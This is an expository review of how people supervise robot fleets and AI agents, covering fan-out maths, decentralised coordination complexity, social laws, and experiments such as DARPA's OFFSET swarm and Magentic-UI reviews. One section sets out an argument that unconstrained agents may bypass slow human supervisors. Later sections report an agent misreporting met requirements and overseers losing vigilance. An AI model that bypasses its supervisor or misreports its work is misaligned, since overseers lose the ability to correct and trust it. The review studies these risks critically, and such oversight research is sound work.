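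Filtering out requests that don't need a person lets one person supervise more agents. If every real request came with one false alarm that took half a minute to dismiss, fan-out would drop from 50 to 35. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes assistants that estimate how valuable an alert is to the person and hold back those of little value. The assistants also had to stop one problem from setting off a series of alerts as events moved further from the plan. Experts judged fewer than 10% of the remaining alerts to be unwanted. This doesn't show how many useful alerts such a filter might hold back, which matters more when a missed alert could mean an injury.

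Supervisors can also reduce future requests by teaching the robots. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 robots that shared one control program and improved it with data from each intervention. At first, the method left stuck robots idle so that supervisors could spend their time demonstrating the task to fewer robots. It achieved up to 8.8 times as much performance per unit of human effort as the alternatives tested. Leaving robots idle during that period is easier to accept in a laboratory than on city pavements.

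Requests can take less time if the supervisor draws a route on the screen instead of driving the robot along it. But Sycara and Lewis note that spending more time on a robot may let it run longer before it needs help again, while the others wait longer in the queue. Answering short requests first can also reduce waiting. If half of the 100 simultaneous requests take 0.5 minutes and half take 1.9, this order clears 50 robots in five minutes and cuts the average wait from about 12 minutes to between 8 and 9. However, it leaves the longest cases until last, and these may include a robot that has hit a pedestrian.

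Leaving supervisors some free time can improve a team's performance. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated supervisors who could use free time to help robots before the robots' performance became unacceptable. Teams did best when supervisors kept half their capacity free, though that figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that extra attention improves a robot's performance. Two supervisors with five robots each also outperformed one fully occupied supervisor with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication. This result doesn't show whether the gain is worth a second salary.

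### Why better robots leave harder work

More capable robots need help less often, so fan-out should rise, but it rises less than the drop in requests suggests because robots usually learn the easy cases first. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and take 0.75 minutes each, while 20% are hard and take 3 minutes. The average is 1.2 minutes, as before. If the robots learn to handle all the easy cases, each robot needs help only once every five hours, but every request now takes 3 minutes. Fan-out doubles from 50 to 100, although requests have fallen by four-fifths.

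The supervisor also no longer gets practice from the easy cases, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. Cummings and Mitchell add that in an unfamiliar situation the supervisor may not understand enough to tell whether the system is working. If lack of practice increased the time for a hard case from 3 minutes to 4, fan-out would fall to 75. An organization that had already assigned 100 robots to each person would have more work than its staff could ever finish.

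### Speed without accuracy

All these formulas measure how many requests people handle, without accounting for wrong answers. A supervisor who approves every detour after six seconds has a fan-out of 600. If 2% of answers are wrong when people take 1.2 minutes for each, a fully occupied supervisor makes one mistake an hour. If halving that time raises the error rate to 10%, fan-out doubles to 100, but the supervisor makes ten mistakes an hour.

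Mistakes by the robots can distort the figures in the same way. A robot that takes the wrong road without detecting its mistake sends no request, so its neglect time looks longer and its fan-out higher. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end. Judged by its current speed, it is doing well, and only someone who sees the whole map would know to intervene.

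## Simplifying the task so that agents need no supervisor

Operators can also reduce requests by changing the task instead of the robots or the staff. Such complexity reduction means restricting the task, the surroundings or the messages so that agents need fewer judgements to coordinate. Suppose a traffic rule stops robots from getting in each other's way, which had caused half of the fleet's 200 hourly requests. The five supervisors' utilisation falls from 80% to 40%, and by the Erlang C formula the mean wait falls from 40 seconds to less than 2. Adding a sixth supervisor instead would cut the wait only to about 10 seconds.

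### Why unrestricted coordination is hard

The usual model of the unrestricted problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The later Friday assistants used a Markov decision process, which the Dec-POMDP extends to several agents. Each agent sees only part of the situation, the outcome of each step depends on all the agents' actions, and the agents share one reward. Before operation starts, a planner must give each agent a policy, which specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent might make.

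The number of possible policies grows very fast with the number of decisions. Suppose a robot observes only whether the way ahead is clear or blocked, then chooses to go or wait, and does this five times. It could face 62 sequences of observations when choosing, and a policy picks go or wait for each one, so there are 2⁶², or about 4.6 billion billion, possible policies. The robot cannot safely forget older observations, because they may hold clues about a partner it cannot see.

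*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) proved that solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. A single agent that sees everything can plan in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, but no polynomial-time method can solve every Dec-POMDP.

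This bound follows from a theorem separating the two classes, so it does not depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Bernstein and his co-authors conjectured that exact methods need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents sees one position in a grid, without knowing the other's, and must name a tile for it. The agents score full marks only if their tiles could belong to one consistent pattern. To guarantee this, they must agree beforehand on a pattern for the whole grid, which may have exponentially many positions.

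*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the agents' lack of a common belief about the state of the world. A channel that makes every observation public removes this difficulty because the agents can then plan as one, but only if communication is not penalized. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011, first published in 2004), Goldman and Zilberstein found that messages that carry a penalty leave the worst case as hard as before. The agents must then also work out when a message is worth sending. According to earlier work they cite, settling for a near-optimal plan does not help in the worst case either.

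A human supervisor cannot avoid these results. People settle for a plan that works, and designers can do the same if they restrict the problem first.

### Agents that do not affect each other

*Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) studies agents that always know their own state and don't affect each other's movements or observations. These restrictions lower the problem's complexity to NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method for every NP-complete problem, but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

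The drop occurs because an agent's present state now contains all the useful information about its past. In the five-step example, the robot needs only one choice for each of two observations at each step, which makes ten choices and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible policies.

Dividing the work remains difficult. In an example with three Mars rovers, some sites lie on the border between two rovers' areas. At one site, a second visit adds nothing to the 9 points from the first. At another, one visit earns 5 points but two earn 15, because the data complement each other. Each rover's best route therefore depends on where the others go, although they never meet. If the value of each rover's work did not depend on the others, the problem would split into separate single-agent problems, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Goldman and Zilberstein found that the problem is also easy when the agents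 share a single goal and every action carries the same penalty. For example, rovers that must all meet at the lander can each take their own quickest route.

Delivery robots on a shared pavement do not qualify, because a robot standing in a gap blocks the next one. The reconnaissance aircraft in an example by Becker and his co-authors do qualify, but only because each square of the model's grid represents a mile of airspace, which several aircraft can share. An operator could get a similar effect by giving each robot its own streets, but some robots would then stand idle while orders piled up in the next district.

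### Rules fixed in advance

Designers can limit what each agent may do when agents must share space. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could plan for all of them. If everyone programmed freely and a central arbiter settled the conflicts, the arbiter might get more requests than it could handle. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, rules that every programmer follows and can expect the others to follow. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a path, they avoid meeting head-on without having to negotiate or ask an arbiter.

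How much such a law lengthens the robots' routes depends on what they can sense. For robots that cannot detect each other, Shoham and Tennenholtz prescribed one fixed, snaking route through every cell of a square grid. All robots move constantly, so they never collide. But on a ten-by-ten grid, a robot must make 99 moves to return to the cell it has just left.

Robots that can detect others one cell away can do much better. Their law lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, so robots can take close to the shortest route. A simple rule of giving way to the right was rejected because it soon leads to deadlock. For example, if four robots reach a crossroads at the same time, each waits for the one on its right. The better law also needs room, because with ten robots the lanes lie 20 cells apart.

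*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to actions with uncertain results and gave designers a way to compare laws. In its simplest example, two agents start in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid and want to swap places. Without a law, neither can be sure of avoiding a collision, so neither is sure of any reward. If a law allows them to move only clockwise, both reach their destinations.

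Their measure starts from the value E that an agent would expect if it planned as though the others did nothing. This is far simpler than planning for everyone. Ten robots with five possible moves each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint moves at every step, but a robot that plans alone considers only five. The measure α is the share of E that the law guarantees the agent when all the others obey it and plan in the same way.

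A strict law usually raises α and lowers E. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 2 mph limit gives each robot six expected deliveries per shift, of which it keeps 95%, while a 4 mph limit gives it ten, of which it keeps half. The slow limit guarantees 5.7 deliveries and the fast one 5. If robots kept 60% under the fast limit, it would guarantee 6, more than the slow limit.

### Ten robots on ten cells

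Suppose ten delivery robots work on a loop of pavement divided into ten cells. If any number of them may share a cell, they have 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, joint positions. A planner would have to consider all of these to find the best move for every robot in each joint position, even before allowing for what each robot cannot see.

If the loop is made one-way and a robot moves forward only when the next cell is free, each robot has to track only which cell it is in, so that it can stop at its destination, and whether the next cell is free. That gives 10 × 2 = 20 cases however many robots join, so an engineer can check them all by hand.

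The rule makes trips longer. An average trip to another cell takes five moves on the one-way loop, but would take 2.8 if robots could travel in either direction and pass each other.

It also limits how many robots can use the loop. If all ten are on it, the cell ahead of each robot is occupied and none can move. With nine, only one robot can move at a time, so a full lap takes 90 steps. With five, once they have spread out, all can move at every step and a lap takes ten. The operator therefore has to keep about half the fleet off the loop, for example in loading bays. No robot can infer this limit from its own 20 cases, so someone has to set it in advance.

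### Small vocabularies

Agents that exchange messages must also understand them the same way. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) describes a trade-off between small and large languages. A small language can give each word one precise meaning, but it can express little, and the receiver must have learned the same version. A large language lets the sender explain and rephrase, but the extra words may add contradictions. Burgess compares a fast-food menu, which lets a kitchen work almost mechanically, with a diner where customers describe the breakfast they want.

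The robots on the loop need only a few simple messages. Each could broadcast its cell number, plus one signal for a breakdown. According to Goldman and Zilberstein's analysis, agents that can communicate directly can achieve the best possible coordination by exchanging only what each has observed, so the robots do not also need to discuss plans or negotiate priority.

However, a robot next to an injured pedestrian has no suitable signal to send. If it sends the breakdown signal, the other robots will treat the accident like a flat battery. The designer can add a signal for accidents, but must then update every robot, including those owned by other companies.

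### Policies with a fixed end state

A message can also get lost or arrive twice. If a supervisor tells a robot to reverse two metres and the command arrives twice, the robot reverses four metres. A command to go to bay 4 has the same effect whether it arrives once or twice.

Burgess built this property into CFEngine, a program that has managed computers in data centres since 1993. An agent on each machine compares its settings with a policy and corrects any difference. In simplified notation, where q is any starting state, q* is the state the policy describes and π is the operation that applies the policy, CFEngine's design requires

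π(q) = q* and π(q*) = q*

The operation takes a machine from any starting state to the desired state, q* (the first equation), and makes no further change once the machine is there (the second). Mathematicians call q* a fixed point, and Burgess calls the process convergence. An administrator of 1,000 machines does not have to know the state of each one or repair them one by one. If someone changes a setting by mistake, the agent restores it on its next run.

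Convergence needs an end state that the agent can recognise and reach. It does not constrain the route, so a robot on its way to bay 4 might still hit somebody. Two convergent policies can also conflict, even if each is sound on its own. If one agent keeps a gate open for deliveries and another keeps it closed for security, each will undo the other's work indefinitely.

### Merging agents that depend on each other

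Some tasks need such close timing that messages are unsuitable for coordinating them. Bryson argues in *Where Should Complexity Go?* that designers should usually build parts that need extensive real-time coordination as modules of one agent. Programmers can then use ordinary software methods and a central mechanism to decide which module acts. For example, the legs of a six-legged robot run nearly identical programs but must move at different times, and negotiation between them might not finish before the next step.

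Bryson recommends keeping complexity inside agents and making communication between them the simplest part of the system. In one version of her simulation of 16 primate-like agents, an agent signals when it starts to groom another, and the other holds still, without either describing its plans.

The two box-pushing robots that Sycara and Lewis described are good candidates for merging. A single controller that receives both robots' observations can push both corners at once, so nobody has to switch between the robots. It also avoids the difficulty of the Dec-POMDP, because no observation is private. But a merged agent has to deal with the joint positions again, and on the ten-cell loop these grow from 100 for two robots to 10 billion for ten. The controller also needs a fast, reliable link to every robot, and if the controller fails, all the robots stop. Bryson accepts separate agents where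 communication is slow or costly, as it is for robots spread across a city.

### Cases that the rules do not cover

Each of these methods depends on its designers' assumptions about the world. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that all robots move in step and that each move takes a known time. On the loop, the designer assumed that an occupied cell would eventually become free.

If a robot breaks down there, the one behind it finds the next cell occupied and waits, as the rule requires, and so does every robot behind that one. The whole loop stops, but no robot has reason to ask for help because none meets a case outside its 20 cases. A builders' barrier would also stop the loop, even if the robots could easily go round it the wrong way.

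A time limit solves part of this problem. A robot that has waited five minutes could ask a supervisor, who can allow an exception. But all the robots stuck behind the fault will reach the limit at about the same time, so the supervisor gets many requests at once about one breakdown. Even if a simple rule removes most requests, the operator may still need someone competent to handle the rest.

### Participants who do not comply

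A traffic rule also fails if some participants ignore it. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) notes that research on social laws since Shoham and Tennenholtz has essentially assumed unconditional obedience, and calls relaxing this assumption an urgent problem. Fernandez et al.'s guarantee, for example, holds only if every agent obeys.

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* points out that an agent may gain by breaking a law that the others keep. On the loop, a robot whose destination is one cell behind it needs nine moves if it obeys the rule, but only one if it reverses into an empty cell. If it meets another robot head-on, though, both may wait forever, because the rule doesn't cover oncoming traffic.

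When one company owns all the robots, it can program them to comply. But several companies may share a public pavement, and each has reason to favour its own deliveries. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* considers a designer who controls only some of the agents, while an outsider builds one that pursues its own performance regardless of the rules. It proposes making the designer's agents sophisticated enough to remove the temptation to cheat. Regulators can instead make a common procedure compulsory, as they have with collision avoidance equipment on large aircraft. Neither approach works on pedestrians, cyclists or dogs, so a robot still needs a way to stop safely when one of them behaves unexpectedly.

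### Agents that stop waiting for people

People can also fail to do what an agent expects of them. Burgess analyses this with Promise Theory, a framework he proposed in 2004 to describe autonomous software such as CFEngine. Its basic principle is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. The receiver of an offer or instruction decides whether to accept it, so a command has no effect unless the receiver is built or willing to follow it.

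In Burgess's account, a tightly constrained agent waits for a person, but one with more freedom may conclude that the person has broken a promise to reply in time and is untrustworthy. It might then reuse an old answer or find an online substitute that seems good enough. He argues that, without strict constraints, advanced agents have nothing to gain from dealing with slow humans.

The agents in Scerri's model also stop waiting, but a designer has set the terms by comparing the wait cost with the value of a human decision. Burgess worries about an agent that makes this comparison by its own standards, which may give no weight to a person's right to decide. He argues from speed and incentives, and cites no experiment in which an agent abandoned its supervisor.

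The argument also leaves out permission, which only the supervisor may be able to give. If a payment system releases money only with an approver's key, an agent cannot pay by reusing an old answer. Designers can therefore make waiting worthwhile by controlling access, as long as the agent cannot obtain the key or find another way to pay.

### Convergence as a safeguard

Burgess also claims that convergent outcomes are "the only plausible safeguard" for safety-critical goals. CFEngine's long use in data centres is good evidence that convergence can govern many autonomous agents without a person approving each repair. Convergence also suits unreliable conditions, since a late or repeated correction does no harm, and a separate program can inspect the result, so nobody has to trust an agent's report of what it did.

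But computer settings are unusually well suited to convergence, because software can read them exactly and usually change them back. CFEngine's record shows that convergence works for these settings, but not that it is the only approach that could work elsewhere. Burgess also recommends programmed shutdown and limits on how fast agents act, both of which can protect people even when no one can define a perfect end state.

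The claim is harder to apply to agents built on language models. Burgess himself describes a prompt as a vague limit on what the model may do, and says the response is not precisely predictable. Running the same instruction twice may therefore lead to different end states, which violates the second of CFEngine's equations. Giving every agent the same model does not help enough, because each interprets messages in its own context. Coordination failures have occurred in experiments on groups of such agents.

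Designers can restore some certainty by putting the convergent part outside the model. For example, a language-model agent could propose changes to a server, while an ordinary program accepts only a fixed set of commands and keeps restoring the approved settings. Burgess makes the related point that the required outcome constrains computer code no matter who writes it. Tests can reject a program that gives wrong results, regardless of how the agents discussed it, but they cannot catch errors nobody thought to test for.

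This works less well for a task such as answering a complaint fairly, because no program can reliably tell whether an answer is fair. Small vocabularies have a similar limit. A form that allows only "approve", "refuse" or "ask for details" makes the agent's decision clear, but the agent still has to interpret the customer's open-ended letter before choosing.

Convergence also comes too late for irreversible actions. If an agent sends a customer's medical records to a stranger, restoring the correct address in the database does not bring them back. The recipient has to be checked before the records are sent, and if software cannot judge whether the recipient is entitled to them, the agent has to wait for a person who can.

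## Experiments on people supervising robots and AI agents

Several experiments have measured how well people judge cases that software cannot, first with robots and more recently with AI agents. The studies of uncrewed aircraft that Cummings and Mitchell reported had already linked heavy workloads to worse performance. In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Cummings and others, in which operators who shared the planning with software performed worse when the software asked for new plans too often.

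### Pairs of people with six drones

Ramchurn's team tested what changes when drones divide the work among themselves and a person can overrule them. They recruited 40 people from university departments, 26 of them computer science undergraduates, and paired them. One partner planned the work of six simulated drones while the other searched the camera pictures for 20 hidden targets. Each pair did four runs of up to ten minutes. In two runs the planner assigned every drone by hand, and in the other two an algorithm called max-sum proposed the assignments.

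In max-sum, each drone receives a number for every task it could do, showing how much the whole group would gain given travel times, priorities and the other drones' options. The drone picks the task with the highest number. If the planner assigned a drone by hand, the program removed that drone's other options and the rest of the group adjusted their tasks to fit. When a drone failed, the others worked out a new plan, which the planner had to approve.

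The algorithm saved effort but did not help the pairs find more targets. Planners assigned drones by hand about 5 times per run with the algorithm and about 26 times without it. In runs where three of the six drones failed, pairs completed an average of 5.9 search tasks with the algorithm and 2.6 without it, but results varied so much between pairs that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

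Planners also rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. When no drone failed, they found the work harder with the algorithm (35.2 points) than without it (28.9). When drones failed, they found it slightly easier with the algorithm (29.9 against 31.0). The interviews suggest this was because the algorithm replaced some of the planning with checking. One participant kept an eye on each new allocation "just to make sure", and others changed allocations they disagreed with.

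The planners also found uses for the algorithm that its designers had not built in. Some sent two drones to an important area in case one failed, knowing that the software would reassign the lost drone's task.

Each pair did the run with failures right after the matching run without them, and performance declined over the session, so tiredness may explain part of the apparent effect of the failures. The comparison between hand planning and max-sum is more reliable because half of the pairs started with each method.

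### When the number of drones changes

The number of robots a person has to watch also changes when robots fail or join the group. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an online study of these changes with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the participant named its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw groups of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two between clips. The other 18 saw groups of 8 to 24, and the number changed by up to 16.

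After small changes in the number of drones, the ratings depended on the direction of the change. Twelve drones generally felt no harder after a clip with ten than after another clip with twelve, and sometimes felt easier. After a clip with fourteen, they felt no easier and sometimes harder. Accuracy hardly changed. With jumps of eight or more drones, the ratings no longer showed this pattern, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. An operator who moves one supervisor's robots to a colleague during a break creates a jump of this kind.

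Hunt and colleagues think that a large, sudden change in the number of robots shocks people and resets their sense of effort. They suggest adding robots gradually and removing them in larger steps. The evidence for a reset is weak, because they had predicted that larger changes would move workload ratings further from the level for an unchanged group, but the ratings moved closer to it. The task also didn't require people to decide what a drone should do, and the researchers note that software could handle most such monitoring.

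### One commander and more than 100 vehicles

OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested much larger groups of robots at army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their data come from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where drones and ground robots searched a mock town for information, hostile devices and a high-value target. On the main days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

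The commander sat in a separate room with a virtual reality headset and could not see the vehicles directly. The team had written a plan in advance, and the commander started each phase of it with a signal. Between phases, the commander picked tactics from a menu, such as surveying a building. The commander could name particular vehicles or a group, or let the software choose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries returned to the launch area automatically.

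Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Software used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale up to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates reached that level, about half an hour out of 17 hours. In three outdoor shifts between 12 and 14 November, the commanders' own ratings averaged 35 to 37 out of 100. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said that overload was frequent but lasted only a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions.

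This is strong evidence that one person can direct a very large group outdoors, but the 3.2% figure is less reliable than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of another task. A fixed average cannot show when a commander had too much to look at, which is a likely form of overload in virtual reality. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values from a realistic range. The software that estimated workload had been trained on data from people supervising a simulated aircraft indoors. Because of rain, four of the twelve measured shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

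There were only two commanders, and both had worked on the system since 2017. Colleagues in the field laid out the vehicles, swapped batteries and watched for danger. The two commanders shared control of the swarm during the largest deployment, which had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles. A company that copied this arrangement would save money on commanders but would still have to pay a field crew.

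### A simulated operator

Field exercises are too expensive to repeat with every possible team, so researchers also simulate them. *Should we get involved?* (2025) models teams of 4, 6, 8 or 10 robots dismantling a nuclear site, with no human participants. A task fails with probability (R + D)/200, where R is the robot's total radiation dose, including the dose from the task, and D is the task's difficulty. The researchers assumed that an operator who takes over a robot to help with its task cuts D to a third. If R is 20 and D is 60, this help lowers the chance of failure from 40% to 20%.

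Runs with such help had 2.8 fewer failed tasks on average than runs without a person. When the operator instead took over a robot for another purpose, there were 9.1 more failures. Both results follow largely from the model's assumptions that the first kind of operator helps and the second abandons the robot's task. Still, they illustrate that an intervention can disrupt a group even when the person has a good reason for it. The simulation varied the number of robots but not the number of operators, so it cannot show how many people a team needs.

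The same paper describes a 2019 simulation by Humann and Pollard in which one operator could control at most three surveillance robots. Such limits depend on how much attention each robot needs, so neither three nor 100 carries over to another task.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

AI agents that use a web browser often record their steps, with descriptions and screenshots, so that someone can check the work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this. Each study used an agent called Magentic-UI and had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

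In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations also point to a weakness in the flowchart, which did not show whether the agent had carried out each step well. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed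 reasonable.

In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and compared this version with the ordinary display. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) with the ordinary display to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new version. The published averages imply that the gain came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

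With the new display, participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who missed one were also more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. This could matter more than the time saved, because a confident supervisor has less reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks on the checklist raised participants' confidence. The researchers had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so participants saw a tick even where the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

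The study had 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and the researchers acknowledge its low statistical power. Still, its results are no reason to expect that a clearer display alone will make people reliable reviewers.

### Supervising agents on manipulative web pages

Reviewing a finished task comes too late if the agent has already given away personal data. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied supervision during the task. Dark patterns are designs that push users into choices against their interests, such as a consent box that is already ticked. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and first tested six agents on them. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the patterns on its own and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

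They then gave 22 people eight tasks to do alone and eight in which they watched a recording of Operator. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue to approve the agent's actions, or skip it to reject them. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two. Only about 11 people did each task each way, so the declines may be due to chance.

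In the 11 tasks that Operator had handled alone, at least 91% of the supervising participants avoided the trap. They did much worse in the five tasks where Operator had needed a person.

| Trap | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Consent already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
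| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |

Operator was right to ask in these cases, and people supervising it did better than people alone in four of the five. But the decisions it handed them were ones that people also find hard, and a request for confirmation does not protect someone who cannot see what is wrong with the page.

Supervisors also noticed less manipulation, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Supervisors avoided many traps without recognising them, because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. That habit is useful, but every page in the experiment contained a trap, so the results cannot show how many harmless tasks they would have stopped.

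Overall, people rejected choices from the agent that they would have accepted on their own, so automation bias did not dominate. It did affect how they paid attention, and it would probably have done more damage with a less careful agent than Operator.

### Short sessions and frequent errors

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, so they probably overstate how well people supervise. Ramchurn's pairs got worse within four short runs, while a supervisor of delivery robots works a whole shift. OFFSET came closer to real working conditions, with shifts of up to three and a half hours in cold weather, but its commanders were experts on their own system.

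Errors were also far more common than in a service people would be willing to use. Half of the answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong. Automation bias would probably be stronger with an agent that makes one mistake in 100 tasks, so catching 13 of 24 errors may be closer to a best case than a typical one.

Simulated stakes could make people check more or less carefully than they would in real use. Tang's participants used fictional personal details, and they might have read the terms more carefully if their own data had been at risk. But people in the Magentic-UI studies said they would put less effort into checking everyday tasks than they had in the experiment. The choice of participants is just as hard to correct for, because students and technology workers learn a new interface quickly but lack an experienced dispatcher's knowledge of which roads are dangerous and which reports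 to distrust.

None of the experiments with AI agents varied how many approval requests a person received, so they do not show whether a supervisor who gets 40 an hour, as in the delivery example, would start approving them without reading them.

### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

Short experiments also cannot show what happens to people who supervise agents for years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that these people get worse at supervising.

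They argue that agents produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them, so users approve one request after another and stop paying close attention. Users also lose practice, as Bainbridge warned. If developers then train agents on these approvals, they reward plans that are easy to approve, which may discourage checking even more.

The cited studies support some of these steps separately. An observational study at several medical centres linked the use of AI in colonoscopy to a loss of skill among endoscopists. In an experiment with brain recordings, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Research found that software developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A 2021 experiment found that people relied less on wrong advice when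 the system made them think first, though they tended to like such systems less.

None of this evidence, as Mitchell and her co-authors describe it, comes from following supervisors of AI agents for months and counting the errors they catch. Endoscopists who work with AI still perform the examination themselves, and because that study was observational, it cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the ability to spot a bad payment. The last step, that training on careless approvals could produce agents that encourage carelessness, is a plausible hypothesis, and the paper calls the feedback loop "potential".

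One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These reasons explain why supervision is hard, but people can still get better at it with practice. The best counterexample is the OFFSET commanders. After four years on the project, spending three to eight hours a week in the interface, they could direct a swarm that a newcomer could not have managed. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study also expected to learn over time which parts of the agent's work needed checking.

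But the commanders practised supervision itself, and they understood the system because they had built it. An employee who approves an agent's work without ever doing the task has neither advantage. The evidence fits the narrower claim that supervisors lose the skills they no longer use.

Mitchell and her co-authors think better explanations and displays help but won't solve the problem, and the third Magentic-UI study supports their view. A review of 106 experiments gives a more general reason for doubt, since people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Grunde-McLaughlin's team cites this review, along with several studies in which agents did better with human help than without it.

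Mitchell and her co-authors propose remedies such as breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether supervisors catch them, as security staff do with images of fake threats in baggage scanning. To test their main claim, the delivery company could slip a fake request for a dangerous detour into each supervisor's queue every day, then compare the share supervisors refuse in the first month with the share a year later. Staff might object to this monitoring, which Mitchell and her co-authors warn is a form of workplace surveillance.

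### Why commanders cope while reviewers miss errors

One person directed 100 vehicles, while another, reviewing a single record of an agent's work, missed almost half of the wrong answers. These results contrast partly because the experiments measured different things. The OFFSET figure of 3.2% describes how hard the commander was working, not how many of the commander's decisions were wrong. The Magentic-UI figures count wrong decisions, which a reviewer can make without feeling overloaded.

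The decisions also differ. An OFFSET commander chose from a menu of tactics, and one choice could set a whole group in motion. A voice announced any tactic that failed. The reviewer of a web agent had to decide whether an answer was correct when nothing on the screen marked it as wrong. An invented ticket price looks just like a real one, so the reviewer can tell them apart only by checking the source. In the third study, each judgement took almost four minutes, so one person could check about 16 records an hour, however many agents the company ran.

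DARPA had also simplified the surroundings. Tags on walls and boxes stood for hostile people, bystanders and explosives, and the vehicles looked up each tag in a table. In a real town, someone would have to decide whether the figure in a doorway was a fighter or a resident, and a menu would not make that decision easy. One person could manage the swarm because its designers had already removed many of the hardest judgements.

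How many decisions a person can supervise therefore depends on whether they are narrow or open-ended, and the same person may face both kinds in one shift. Approving a £40 payment to a named museum is a narrow decision, even if an AI agent proposes it. A swarm commander who must decide from a blurred picture whether a building is safe to enter faces an open-ended one. A supervisor might handle hundreds of narrow decisions in a day, but a few open-ended ones arriving together could take up all of that person's time.

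## Experiments on AI agents working together without supervision

A supervisor who has time for only a few open-ended decisions must leave the rest to the agents. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how groups of language-model agents work unsupervised, mostly on programming and market tasks that software can score. Some groups failed because one agent lacked a fact another had. In others, the agents exchanged messages but did not act on them, or had instructions that no outcome could satisfy. A simpler structure helped with some of these failures but not all.

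### Missing facts and unread messages

For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of requests for changes to real software projects, as if two programmers had each given an agent a job without telling the other. In some pairs, both jobs changed the same piece of code, so two solutions that each worked alone failed when combined. In others, the two new parts had to exchange data in the same format. A solution that satisfied both programmers always existed, and the table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 agents found one.

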